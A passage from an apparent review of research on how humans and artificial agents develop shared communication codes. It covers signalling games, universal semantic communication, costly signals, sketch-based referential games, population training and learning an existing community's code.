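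The pair that failed had signs for the rooms but did not agree on how to read them. One player used the same sign for both "I am here" and "I am going here", and ignored the partner's attempts to settle on one meaning. Most pairs used timing to separate the two meanings, taking the first sign as the current room and a second sign soon afterwards as the destination.

Pairs could also use the same kind of sign but have different codes. Two pairs drew one to four horizontal lines to show a room's number. One pair numbered the rooms anticlockwise from the top right, and the other numbered them from left to right and top to bottom. If the pairs had swapped players, the new partners would have agreed about rooms 3 and 4 but confused rooms 1 and 2.

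### Showing that a movement is a signal

Galantucci's players at least knew that marks on the pad came from a partner and might mean something. *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) removed that knowledge too. In its embodied communication game, each player moves a stick man around a box of four coloured squares. Both players see both figures move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour. Both players then see all the colours. The colours change at random every round, but the boxes always have at least one in common. A pair's final score is its longest run of successive points.

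The players can communicate only through the movements they also need for getting around, and nobody has the role of sender or receiver. A player who wants to communicate must therefore also show that a movement is a signal. After about 40 minutes, seven of 12 pairs reported that they had managed to communicate, and these pairs scored from 14 to 83. The other five scored between 3 and 7.

Five of the seven successful pairs built their code in roughly the following way:

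1. Both players got into the habit of going straight to one colour, such as red, whenever they had it.
2. A player without red did something odd, such as moving back and forth several times. This was meant as "no red".
3. The partner noticed and chose another colour, even though red was available.
4. After some misses, the two settled on the same second colour, such as blue.
5. The odd movement came to mean "blue", and the players then found it easy to agree on signs for the other two colours.

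The habit of going to red works as a precedent. Each player expects the other to follow it, so a departure stands out, even though the habit itself carries no message. In the other two successful pairs, one player invented a whole code alone and kept using it until the partner worked it out.

To test whether the habit mattered, the researchers ran the game again with 12 new pairs and changed one rule. After a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never available to both players in the next round. Any code from the original game would still have worked, but going to red every time could no longer earn two points in a row. Only two pairs succeeded, down from seven in the original game. The drop was statistically significant, though the samples are small.

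In 17 pairs across both versions, a player made repetitive movements that the researchers counted as an attempt to signal. They counted the partner as having noticed the signal only if the pair went on to build a code with it. By that measure, the partner noticed the signal in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that didn't. This comparison therefore can't separate noticing a signal from agreeing on its meaning.

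The players may also have shared a bias towards red. Three of the six pairs with a default colour chose red, two blue, one green and none yellow. Scott-Phillips and colleagues suggest that people find red more conspicuous, which would make it easier for strangers to settle on the same colour. Artificial agents with different designs might not share such a preference.

### Finding a code by its results

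Players in these games could tell from the score when they had failed to understand each other. Computer scientists have studied how much such feedback can help partners who have no common code. Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* gives the example of a traveller who asks for directions in an unknown language. The traveller can try one interpretation of the answer after another, but this only works if the traveller can recognise the destination on arrival.

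Juba and Sudan (2007) turned this idea into a theorem in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*. A user has a yes-or-no question that is too hard to answer alone. A server can answer it, but the user doesn't know the server's language. The user goes through a list of all possible programs for talking to the server, using each to seek an interactive proof, which is a series of replies that the user can check and that has almost no chance of making a false answer look true. If a program yields no convincing proof, the user tries the next.

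This works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan proved that no method works beyond this class if the server's language is sufficiently unknown. The same limit applies to a user who understands the server perfectly but doesn't trust it. The limit therefore depends on the user's ability to check answers, however much the server knows.

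Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the result to goals of any kind, such as getting a printer to print a page when the computer doesn't know its file format. They call the user's ability to judge progress "sensing". Sensing must be safe, meaning that the user eventually gets a negative indication if the goal isn't being met, and viable, meaning that some strategy with the server produces lasting positive indications. If both conditions hold for a class of servers, a single universal strategy achieves the goal with every server in the class.

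Juba and Sudan assume that the two sides already take turns and know when a message has ended. The server must also remain usable after mistakes, which rules out a printer that locks up permanently when it receives the wrong format. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), a summary of the theory, likewise considers only "forgiving" goals, which the user can still reach after any finite series of errors.

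The user can reach the goal without learning the server's language. If one side swapped the meanings of "left" and "right", and of every related pair of words, both sides might still find the whole conversation sensible. Juba and Sudan accept such cases as successes because the user can't detect them. A universal strategy can therefore lead to the kind of successful misunderstanding that Kondylidis and colleagues produced.

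### What the search costs

Each bit added to the length of the right program can double the number of programs the user has to try. Juba and Sudan show with a password argument that this growth is unavoidable in general. Suppose a server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular string of *k* bits. A wrong guess gives no hint about the right string, so the user may have to try all 2ᵏ strings. That is about a thousand for 10 bits, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40.

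Users can save time if they have a good idea of who they are dealing with. The time needed depends on how far down the list the right strategy comes, so Goldreich and colleagues advise putting the most likely ones first. A user loses no time if the first guess is right, and can still succeed later if it is wrong. The researchers present the universal strategy as a proof of what is possible and don't recommend using it as it stands.

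More detailed feedback also shortens the search. Suppose a receiver has to learn a fixed code with a different symbol for each meaning.

| What the receiver finds out each time | Most failures possible, five symbols | Most failures possible, ten symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it read a message containing every symbol entirely correctly | 119 | 3,628,799 |
| Whether it read one symbol correctly, with the sender repeating that symbol until it does | 10 | 45 |
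| The meaning, shown together with the symbol | 0, after five lesson rounds | 0, after ten lesson rounds |

In the first case, the receiver may have to rule out every code but one. In the second, it can make up to four mistakes with the first of five symbols, three with the next, and so on. In the third, the receiver doesn't have to search, but the partners must be able to see the same thing at the same time.

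Juba and Vempala's *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* shows that finding a universal strategy is the same problem as online learning if every exchange takes one round and reliable feedback follows at once. In online learning, a program makes predictions, finds out whether each was right, and tries to limit its total mistakes. Efficient search methods therefore exist for some simple types of strategy, such as adding up weighted inputs and comparing the total with a threshold. For more complicated strategies, Juba and Vempala argue that users will need richer feedback than success or failure.

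In all of these results, the user does the searching. Juba and Sudan leave open whether it would be easier if the server also tried to understand the user. It could be harder if neither side knew what the other was doing. Suppose two partners have opposite codes for two meanings. If only one of them changes codes after a failure, they understand each other from then on, but if both change, their codes are still opposite and they fail again, just as two lever players do when both switch after a miss. So the partners need to know which of them will adapt, or each must decide at random whether to change until only one does.

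## Codes that separately trained agents arrive at alike

Neither partner has to adapt if both arrive with the same code. With unpenalized, interchangeable symbols this would be a coincidence, since *n* meanings have *n*! equally good codes. But if one code is better than the others for reasons that apply to every agent, each agent can learn it separately, and strangers can use it without an establishment phase. Researchers have tried to bring this about by penalizing some signals more than others and by using signals that can resemble what they mean.

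### Cheap signals for common meanings

Suppose a worker on a noisy building site uses gestures to send three messages to a crane driver. "Lower the load" makes up 60% of the messages, "stop" 30% and "fetch help" 10%. The pair earns 1 point for every message the driver understands, but loses 0.1 points for the effort of raising a finger, 0.2 for raising an arm and 0.3 for jumping. Six codes give each message its own gesture.

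| Finger | Arm | Jump | Average effort | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Stop | Help | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Lower | Help | Stop | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Stop | Lower | Help | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Help | Lower | Stop | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Stop | Help | Lower | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Help | Stop | Lower | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the best code, the commonest message has the cheapest gesture and the rarest message has the most expensive one. This holds in general. Take two meanings with frequencies *p* and *q*, where *p* is larger, and two signals with costs *c* and *d*, where *d* is larger. Giving the cheaper signal to the rarer meaning adds

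(*p* − *q*)(*d* − *c*)

to the average cost. Any code that breaks the order therefore gets cheaper if the pair swaps the two signals back. If all the frequencies and all the costs differ, only one code is best. If two meanings are equally common or two signals cost the same, the product is zero and there is a tie.

Separately trained agents can rely on arriving at the same code only if each signal takes the same effort for all of them and each message is as common for one agent as for another. On a site where accidents are more common than stops, a different code would be best.

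Costs don't guarantee that two learners will find the best code, because all six codes are still equilibria. A worker who jumps for "lower the load" could save 0.2 points by raising a finger instead, but the driver would misread it and the pair would lose a whole point. Pairs can therefore get stuck on a slightly worse code, such as the second one in the table, which earns only 0.02 points less than the best. But if a worker uses that code with a driver who knows the best one, the driver will confuse "stop" with "fetch help", and 40% of their messages will fail.

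### Robot arms that signal by effort

Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) tried this idea with simulated robot arms in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*. The sender received an intent, such as "yes" or "come here", and moved an arm with four joints for five time steps. A receiver watched the movement and had to name the intent. The researchers penalised effort and added random noise to the movements, so that the agents couldn't encode intents in tiny differences. The intents' frequencies followed Zipf's law, so the second most common intent came up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. With ten intents, a receiver that always named the most common one would be right 34% of the time.

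The pairs learned to communicate almost perfectly with their own partners, but none of the training methods produced agents that could immediately communicate with partners from other pairs. In an easier test, the researchers froze the ten senders, trained a new receiver by letting it watch eight of them, and tested it on the other two. The receiver's success measures how similar the senders' codes were. It would probably overstate how well two agents could communicate if neither had ever met an outsider, because the receiver had already watched eight other senders.

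The researchers varied what the sender's partner saw in the original training and what the new observer saw. Each saw either the whole movement or a single number, the energy the movement used. In some runs, the senders first learned in pretraining to use little energy for every intent. The table gives the new observer's success with ten intents.

| What the sender's partner saw in training | What the new observer saw | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
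|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Movement | 30% | 56% |
| Energy | Movement | 34% | 35% |
| Movement | Energy | 61% | 56% |
| Energy | Energy | 55% | 56% |

When the observer had to interpret the movement itself, it usually did no better than always naming the most common intent. It did much better with the energy value, reaching 61% at best. The paper's introduction attributes this result partly to pretraining, but its results table lists the 61% without pretraining and 56% with it.

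The senders had therefore arranged their effort in similar ways, but an observer had trouble discovering this from the movements. Giving the observer the energy value removes this difficulty, because the researchers have already chosen which feature of the movement matters. In one condition the observer managed without the energy value. After pretraining, it reached 56% from movements alone if the senders' original partners had also seen movements.

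Even with the energy value, success fell as the number of intents grew. In the runs without pretraining where the senders' partners had seen movements, the success rate was 97% with two intents, 76% with five and 61% with ten. Always naming the most common intent would have succeeded 67%, 44% and 34% of the time.

The swap formula helps explain the decline. With five intents, the frequencies were about 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09. Putting the two most common intents in the wrong order adds 0.22 to the average energy for every unit of difference between their signals' energies, while swapping the two rarest adds only 0.02. Bullard and colleagues saw the same pattern during training. The most common intent nearly always had the lowest energy, but the rarer ones kept changing places, and some ended up in the wrong order.

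To test whether costs help when the movements are simple, the researchers also replaced the arm with a choice of ten actions, each with its own cost. Agents had five intents with the same uneven frequencies. In cross-play, agents trained with costs scored 0.58, and those trained without them scored 0.15. A second version had 17 actions, many with the same cost. Costs still helped, but they raised the score only from 0.20 to 0.35, below the 0.44 that agents would get by always naming the most common intent.

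### Discovering which signals are interchangeable

Partners who train together can use tied gestures in a way that fails with strangers. Suppose the worker on the building site can raise either the left arm or the right arm, and raising either one lowers the payoff by 0.2. A pair that always works together can use the left arm for "stop" and the right arm for "fetch help", and never has to jump. This code earns 0.86, slightly more than the 0.85 of the best code without the extra gesture. But another pair may have assigned the arms the other way round. If a stranger is equally likely to use either assignment, 80% of messages succeed on average and the payoff drops to 0.66.

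A safer code treats both arms as the same signal, "stop", and keeps the jump for "fetch help". An agent using this code earns 0.85 with any partner who also uses it. Other-Play, which randomly relabels interchangeable options during training, would lead agents to this code, because relabelling can turn a left arm into a right arm but never into a jump. A signal's meaning then depends only on its cost level. However, someone has to specify which signals are interchangeable before training.

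Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED), the method that Bullard and colleagues introduced in 2021, works this out from the agents' own codes:

1. Train several pairs by ordinary self-play and keep only those with the best scores.
2. For every two pairs, search for a relabelling of actions and observations that turns one pair's strategy into the other's as nearly as possible.
3. If the match is close enough, add the relabelling to a list.
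4. Train new pairs with Other-Play, using the relabellings on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until agents do about as well with strangers as with their own partners.

If one pair of workers uses the left arm for "stop" and another uses the right, step 2 finds that swapping the arms turns one code into the other. Finding every symmetry of a game is computationally hard in general, but QED only needs to find the ones that make equally good strategies incompatible. The learned relabellings that later improved cross-play in Hanabi use a similar idea.

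Step 1 matters because pairs can get stuck on inferior codes. Suppose one pair uses a finger for "lower the load" and an arm for "stop", while another has these the wrong way round. Swapping finger and arm would turn one code into the other, but the gestures aren't interchangeable because they take different amounts of effort. If this swap were included in the list, Other-Play would teach agents to ignore a difference they need. Bullard and colleagues warn that poor strategies can lead QED to learn such false equivalences.

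They tested QED on two games with five intents, again with Zipf frequencies. One game had ten actions, each with a different cost. The other had 17 actions. One had the lowest cost, and the other 16 fell into four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. The scores are the average, over ten pairs, of the probability that the receiver gave to the right intent.

| Training | Different costs: own partner | Different costs: stranger | Tied costs: own partner | Tied costs: stranger |
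|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the commonest intent | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best 10% of pairs only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-Play with the symmetries supplied | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When all the costs differed, discarding the weaker pairs raised the score with strangers from 0.42 to 0.96. The game then has a single best code, so pairs that score well enough together must have found the same one, and they can be selected without testing them with strangers. With tied costs, the best pairs could still use different codes, and selection raised the score only to 0.57. QED reached 0.93, the same as Other-Play when the researchers supplied the correct symmetries. The agents scored 0.02 lower with their own partners but 0.69 higher with strangers.

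Bullard and colleagues then ran QED on the second game without costs, without uneven frequencies, and without either. These are the scores with strangers:

| | Equally common intents | Zipf frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The swap formula implies that neither ingredient is enough alone. If all messages are free, *d* − *c* is zero, and if all intents are equally common, *p* − *q* is zero. In both cases every code has the same cost, so strangers have no basis for choosing the same one. The receiver scored 0.27, below the 0.44 for always naming the most common intent, because it spread its probability over all five intents. A receiver that gave each intent a probability equal to its frequency would score 0.28.

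These agents were extremely simple networks with no hidden layers, and Bullard and colleagues left moving bodies for future work. The method is also inherently limited because strangers can tell signals apart only by cost, so each cost level can carry only one meaning. In the game with ties, five intents needed all five cost levels, and a sixth would have had no signal of its own. Agents with thousands of meanings would need thousands of distinguishable costs, and the differences between the rarest meanings would be almost too small to learn.

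### Sketches that strangers can read

Costs just rank signals, so agents can use them to match signals to meanings only if the meanings are ranked too. A drawing can indicate its meaning more directly by looking like what it represents. Kim (*Drawing with Strangers*, 2026) tested whether neural agents would use this resemblance.

In this referential game, the sender draws. It sees an image and chooses the end points of 20 straight strokes, which a program turns into a sketch. The receiver sees the sketch and ten candidate images, one of each class, and must pick the matching one. Gradients pass through the drawing program, so training can use the receiver's mistakes to adjust the sender's drawing directly. In the main experiments, the correct candidate was a different image of the same class as the sender's. For example, the sender might see one handwritten 7 and the receiver another, so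 a sketch that copied details of the first could mislead the receiver.

Kim trained 16 separate groups for each group size. Every agent had one network for drawing and another for interpreting, and within a group any agent could draw for any other. An agent in a group of one played only with itself. Training stopped when accuracy within the group reached a fixed level, so that large groups wouldn't gain an advantage from communicating better internally. Kim then paired senders and receivers from different groups. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

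| Images | Group size | Accuracy within groups | Accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.229 |
| MNIST | 256 | 0.95 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.60 | 0.460 |

Kim calls this ability to communicate across separately trained groups "zero-shot mutual intelligibility". For digits, groups of 256 communicated with each other almost as accurately as they did internally. The median accuracy across all combinations of groups was 0.974 and the average was 0.898, so most groups understood each other almost perfectly and a minority did much worse. The photographs were harder even for agents from the same group, but the increase in accuracy from 0.157 to 0.460 closed about two thirds of the gap to 0.60.

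The result held when Kim changed the number of strokes to 10 or 30, reduced the candidates to five, or stopped training at a higher or lower accuracy. It also held for photographs of faces, where both agents saw the same image. Making the networks four to five times as large, while still training each agent through self-play, brought no systematic improvement. Being able to represent more complicated codes apparently isn't enough to make an agent develop a more widely understood one.

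Accuracy between groups rose much more slowly when only one side varied, whether one receiver trained with many senders or one sender with many receivers. Kim suggests that the other agents adapt to the habits of the one that takes part in every game. A sender with only one receiver can exploit peculiar sketches that happen to work with that receiver, but in a full group those sketches may fail with the next one.

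Kim also found that as the groups grew, members of the same group drew the same image in increasingly different ways, while sketches from separate groups became more alike. In the largest groups, whether two agents had trained together made little difference to how similar their sketches were.

The number of training rounds needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the group, even though the number of possible pairings grew with its square. A group of 256 has 65,536 combinations of sender and receiver, but each agent needed about as much training as in a small group. Training per agent should have increased if every agent had to learn each partner's individual habits, so the agents probably learned something that worked for many partners at once.

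### Whether the sketches resemble their subjects

To find out what the groups had in common using a measure that didn't depend on communication, Kim trained a separate set of senders with no receiver. These senders only had to produce sketches that triggered similar activity in an image-recognition network to the original image. As the groups grew, the sketches from the communication game became more like these reference sketches, whether Kim compared them pixel by pixel or compared compressed descriptions of them.

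Individual agents whose sketches were closer to the references also did better with strangers. The correlation between distance from the reference and success was between −0.50 and −0.74. But the analysis pools agents from small and large groups. Since large groups both drew closer to the references and did better with strangers, some of the correlation would appear even if resemblance had no effect on success. Comparing agents within groups of the same size would give stronger evidence.

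Resemblance may also seem a surprising explanation because, as Kim reports, even the sketches from the largest groups remain highly abstract to the human eye. A neural network measured the resemblance, and what it treats as similar need not look similar to a person. The agents may have understood each other because their networks were similar and so responded to similar features. This is harder to rule out because all of Kim's groups used the same network design and training images.

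The distinction affects which strangers could use the code. In the games with costly signals, the order of the costs is part of the game, and any agent that faces those costs can use it. In the drawing game, the payoffs don't depend on the strokes. If a group swapped its sketch of 3 with its sketch of 7, and its receivers swapped their interpretations too, it would score just as well. Under Other-Play's definition, the sketches are as interchangeable as words. The way the agents see and learn favours one code over another, much like the shared biases that Treutlein and colleagues suggested builders might rely on. Agents with a very different kind of vision might not share the preference.

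### Larger groups with arbitrary symbols

In experiments cited by *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024), larger communities of people created more systematic languages. This gave researchers reason to hope that large groups would also improve codes made of arbitrary symbols, but the paper describes the results from simulated groups as mixed.

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained groups of up to 50 senders and 50 receivers. The sender described an image with ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the receiver had to find it among 1,024 candidates. On everyday photographs not used in training, a single pair was right 96.1% of the time, groups of ten pairs 95.8%, and groups of 50 pairs 95.3%. On photographs of faces, the figures were 89.0%, 91.1% and 90.7%. The best of ten separately trained pairs did about as well as the groups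 on faces and better on the everyday photographs, and training those ten pairs took about as much computing as training one group of ten.

Groups helped more when their members learned from one another. When senders regularly copied the most successful of several senders, groups of 50 pairs reached 96.7% on everyday photographs and 92.8% on faces. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, also recovered part of the expected benefit of group size by giving agents different learning speeds. But all these tests measure the quality of a code inside one group, not whether separate groups understand each other.

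Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, explain mathematically why size alone may do so little. Suppose every sender trains with every receiver. Let π̄(*m* | *x*) be the probability, averaged over all the senders, that message *m* is sent for object *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the frequency of *x*. A receiver that has learned as well as possible will interpret *m* as *x* with probability

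π̄(*m* | *x*) *p*(*x*) / Σ_y π̄(*m* | *y*) *p*(*y*).

What each receiver learns depends only on the average sender, so all the receivers end up the same. Whatever the number of agents, the group as a whole is trying to maximise the same quantity as a single pair, with the average sender in place of the single one.

This quantity does not require the senders to agree. One sender could use A for a cat and B for a dog, while another uses C for a cat and D for a dog, and a receiver that knows all four symbols would always be right. The senders only have to avoid using the same message for different things. Ten symbols from an alphabet of 20 allow about ten trillion messages, which is more than enough for each sender to have its own code.

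Michel and colleagues proposed partitioning, a small change to the training. They treat one sender and one receiver as a single agent, and train each receiver only on the messages of its own sender. Senders still earn rewards when other agents' receivers understand them. Since a receiver can no longer learn every sender's private code, the senders have to make their codes more alike.

One experiment used 20 agents in a ring, where each agent trained with itself and its two neighbours. Agents that had never trained together were then paired.

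| | Photographs: standard | Photographs: partitioned | Made-up objects: standard | Made-up objects: partitioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| New partners from the same ring | 5.4% | 96.2% | 7.8% | 40.4% |

With standard training, accuracy fell almost to zero for agents just two places apart on the ring. With partitioning, agents on opposite sides of the ring still reached about 95% on photographs. The made-up objects, each a combination of four features with ten possible values, were much harder, and results varied widely between pairs.

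Unlike groups that never meet, the new partners in this experiment were connected through a chain of agents that had trained together, so a code could spread around the ring. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) found a similar gradient between communities in contact, with neighbouring codes easier to understand than distant ones.

### Agents that communicate well but keep their own idiolects

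Two agents that play the same roles don't necessarily develop a common code. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019) gave a fruit to one agent and two tools to the other, and the pair had to choose the better tool for the fruit. The agents took turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them picked a tool. Who had the fruit and who went first changed at random, so neither agent could specialise.

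Communicating helped the agents, but they could do fairly well without it because some tools are useful for many fruits. Agents with a memory chose correctly 88.5% of the time without messages and 97.4% of the time with them. In 78% of games, each agent sent at least one message that clearly influenced the other. With kinds of fruit they had not seen in training, they chose correctly 95.3% of the time.

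Yet each agent developed its own idiolect, a private way of using the symbols. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that full symmetry between the partners is not enough to produce a common language. This is probably because nothing in the reward requires an agent to use the same code for speaking and listening, which is also why Ann and Bob can use "zip" in opposite ways.

Larger groups can make idiolects more pronounced. In *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities* (2021), Kim and Oh studied a game in which some agents could see only colours and others only shapes, so they had to combine what they knew. As the groups grew to hundreds of agents, their messages for the same observation became less alike, but they maintained their success rate. Local dialects appeared when agents could communicate only with their neighbours.

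As the sketching groups grew, they too became more varied internally, but they also became more similar to one another. There is no obvious reason for the second change to happen with arbitrary symbols.

### Separating group size from resemblance

Group size alone can't make separately trained groups arrive at the same code, at least if the symbols are interchangeable and the training favours none of them. Relabelling the symbols throughout a group gives an equally good code. Two separate groups with *n* equally common meanings and one symbol for each will therefore average a success rate of 1/*n* with each other, whether they have two members or two thousand. Partitioning doesn't change this. It gives a group one common code, but a relabelled ring is as good as the original, so another group may settle on a different code.

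When messages have several symbols, separately trained groups could in principle come to use a few features in the same way, because relabelling the symbols doesn't change how long a message is or which of its symbols repeat. If training penalizes longer messages, for example, separate groups might all learn to use short messages for common meanings. But most of what ordinary codes convey depends on which symbol stands for what.

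Being able to draw a likeness isn't enough to make separately trained agents' codes alike either. Kim's agents could draw, but those trained in groups of one scored only 0.229 and 0.157 with strangers. An agent that plays with itself can use any set of strokes for a 7, because its receiver will learn whatever its sender draws. The scores are slightly better than chance, so the drawings probably had a little in common from the start.

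In Kim's experiments, group size and the visual channel seem to have worked together. Sketches make some codes easier for many receivers to learn, and using a harder code is a bigger disadvantage in a large group. Michel and colleagues' analysis suggests that this pressure towards easily learned codes comes from the process of learning. A sufficiently capable receiver could in theory memorise the private sketches of all 256 senders, and the group would score as well as with a common code. But learning 256 sets of arbitrary drawings would take a long time, whereas a new sender's sketch is easier to interpret if it shares features with the image. This fits Kim's finding that the training needed per agent hardly grew with the group.

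A further experiment would help to confirm this explanation: the same 16 groups would play the same game with arbitrary symbols instead of strokes. If accuracy between groups stayed at 10% however large the groups grew, that would show that the visual channel is necessary. Kim did not run this comparison, so the case that group size alone is not enough rests on the relabelling argument and on earlier studies that used different games and measured different things.

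The other experiment would reward single agents both for communicating and for drawing sketches that resemble their subjects, and then pair them with strangers. Kim's reference senders learned from resemblance alone, but Kim doesn't report how well receivers from the communication game could read their sketches. If the agents in this experiment did as well with strangers as agents from groups of 256, large groups would help mainly by pushing agents towards resemblance, and builders could get the same benefit without training hundreds of agents together.

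## Learning the code of an existing community

An agent can learn a community's code before meeting its members, as people do when they take language lessons before moving abroad. The symbols are still arbitrary, but the newcomer doesn't have to arrive at the same code independently, because it has evidence about which of the many possible codes the community uses.

### The Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem

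Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, defined this task as the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem (CLAP). They place it between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes ad hoc teamwork as the study of agents that work with unknown teammates without prior coordination. Researchers in both fields usually assume that an agent knows very little about its future partners. In a CLAP, the newcomer's builder has records of the community playing a game, as well as the game itself for practice. Each record shows what the speaker observed, what message it sent, what the listener observed, and what the listener then did.

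The newcomer replaces one member of the community and has to do well from the first episode. If Π₋ₖ stands for the remaining members and *R* for the team's average total reward, the builder is looking for the strategy π that maximises

*R*({π} ∪ Π₋ₖ).

The newcomer can't practise with the community beforehand, because its mistakes might disrupt the community's work.

These records contain more than an eavesdropper would normally learn, because the builder in a CLAP knows both what the speaker said and what it was looking at. Someone who intercepts radio messages between two ships hears only the words.

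### Imitation and translation

Suppose the members of a community guide one another to goals, and each member's goal is visible only to its partner. In one record of their interactions, the speaker saw that the listener's goal was in the north and sent the message K, and the listener turned left. Cope and McBurney compare two ways of learning the community's code from such records.

The first is behaviour cloning, or plain imitation. One network learns to predict the speaker's message from what the speaker observes, and another learns to predict the listener's action from what the listener observes and the message it received.

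The second method has the newcomer learn some other code first:

1. The builder trains a practice community from scratch in self-play. Its members learn to play the game and develop a code of their own, in which A might mean north.
2. For each record, the training procedure works out what a practice agent would have sent if it had seen what the speaker saw. Here the answer is A.
3. A translator for speaking learns to turn A into K, and a translator for listening learns to turn K into A. Both also take the newcomer's current observation into account.
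4. In the real game, the newcomer composes each message in its practice code and translates it before sending. It translates incoming messages into the practice code and then acts on them as it learned to in self-play.

| | Imitation learns | Translation learns |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Goal in the north → send K | A → send K |
| Listening | K, in this position → turn left | K → A |

The two translators needn't be opposites, because a community can use a different code in each direction, as Ann and Bob did with "zip".

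A simple calculation shows why translation may need fewer records. Suppose there are eight goals, each with its own symbol, and 25 positions on the board. A translator for listening has to learn eight pairs of symbols. An imitator that learns each case separately needs the right action for 8 × 25 = 200 combinations of symbol and position. If *n* kinds of record are equally common, seeing each kind at least once takes

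*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

records on average. That is about 22 for eight kinds and about 1,180 for 200. Neural networks generalise between similar positions, so the real difference should be smaller.

### When practice with another code helps

Cope and McBurney first tested both methods with three agents on a five-by-five grid. Each agent had to reach a goal that it couldn't see from more than one square away, while another agent knew roughly where that goal was. With records from 100 episodes, both kinds of newcomer did as well as the agent they replaced. The researchers then kept only the records in which that agent was in the first two columns of the grid. The translating newcomer did as well as before, but the imitator did much worse, since it had no examples of what to do in the other columns.

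In their second game, two agents drove through a continuous space, each towards a goal in one of eight possible places. Each knew only its partner's goal. The researchers varied the number of recorded episodes from 10 to 1,000. Translation did clearly better with few episodes, but imitation overtook it with many.

The result changed when the researchers added a pit in the middle, where agents lost many points. The community had learned to avoid the pit, so its records contained few examples of driving there. An imitator that makes a small mistake can end up in an unfamiliar place like this, make worse mistakes and never recover. Even with 1,000 recorded episodes, imitation did much worse than without the pit, while translation was hardly affected.

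Practising with another code therefore helps when records are scarce or leave out situations the newcomer may face. With plenty of representative records, it can hinder the newcomer, perhaps because it can only understand distinctions that its practice code makes. If that code has a single symbol for two neighbouring goals, the listening translator has to merge two of the community's symbols.

The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from having learned a code and how much from having learned to drive. The imitator had learned neither before it saw the records. Testing a newcomer that practised driving alone and then learned the code by imitation would help separate the two effects.

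Cope and McBurney also tried the methods on recordings of a person who controlled both vehicles for 70 episodes and could see both goals. The person sent no messages, so the researchers added "accelerate", "turn clockwise" or "turn anti-clockwise" to the recordings, as if the partner had just ordered each action. The researchers then drove one vehicle themselves, following messages from an agent without knowing which agent it was. Only the translating agent's messages got them to their goal faster than random messages did. This was a small test of whether an agent can learn to give three kinds of order that the driver already understood.

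### Joining a group of differently built networks

In these experiments, the newcomer had the same network design as the community. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, tested newcomers with a different design and let them practise with the community. The researchers had in mind robots or self-driving cars from different makers, which may need to refer to the same object even though they process images differently.

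The researchers took seven image-recognition networks that others had already trained, which differed in design, training images or training method. They left these networks unchanged and added small trainable parts for sending and receiving. The sending part had 6,000 to 66,000 parameters, compared with more than 20 million in each image network. Each message was a list of 16 numbers instead of discrete symbols. The receiver turned each of 64 candidate images into a similar list and chose the image whose list, treated as a vector, was closest in direction to the message.

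When all seven networks trained together, they picked the right image 96.8% of the time on average. To test newcomers, Mahaut and colleagues trained a smaller community and froze it, then trained only the parts they had added to the new network.

| Existing community | New sender's accuracy | New receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sender and one receiver | 88% | 94% |
| Six senders and six receivers | 95% | 96% |

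Newcomers also succeeded more consistently with the larger community. One sender's accuracy stayed below 40% when it joined a pair but reached 90% when it joined a community of six. A code that works for several networks probably depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

Newcomers with the same image network as the existing agents became nearly perfect within one pass through the training images (about 45,000). Newcomers with a different network also learned quickly at first, and reached high accuracy in fewer passes than the 28 it took to train all seven networks from scratch. But each agent in that training played in only a seventh of the games, equivalent to four full passes. Adding a newcomer therefore clearly takes less training than retraining everyone, but it is less clear how much time the newcomer itself saves.

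The newcomer adopts the community's code here, but it needs a lot of help from the training procedure, which gives a new receiver the right answer after every game and trains a new sender with gradients through the channel. Two machines that met outside training therefore could not learn this way.

The type of message may also have made learning easier. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that the image networks already represented pictures in similar ways, so a small added part was enough to connect them. When the messages were discrete symbols, the researchers saw signs that each sender kept its own code and receivers learned all of them, as happened in the naming experiments when speakers and listeners had fixed roles.

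### Finding out what a listener understands

A speaker who already knows several codes must instead find out which of them the listener understands. A tourist guide who speaks ten languages might try German, see a blank look, and switch to Italian.

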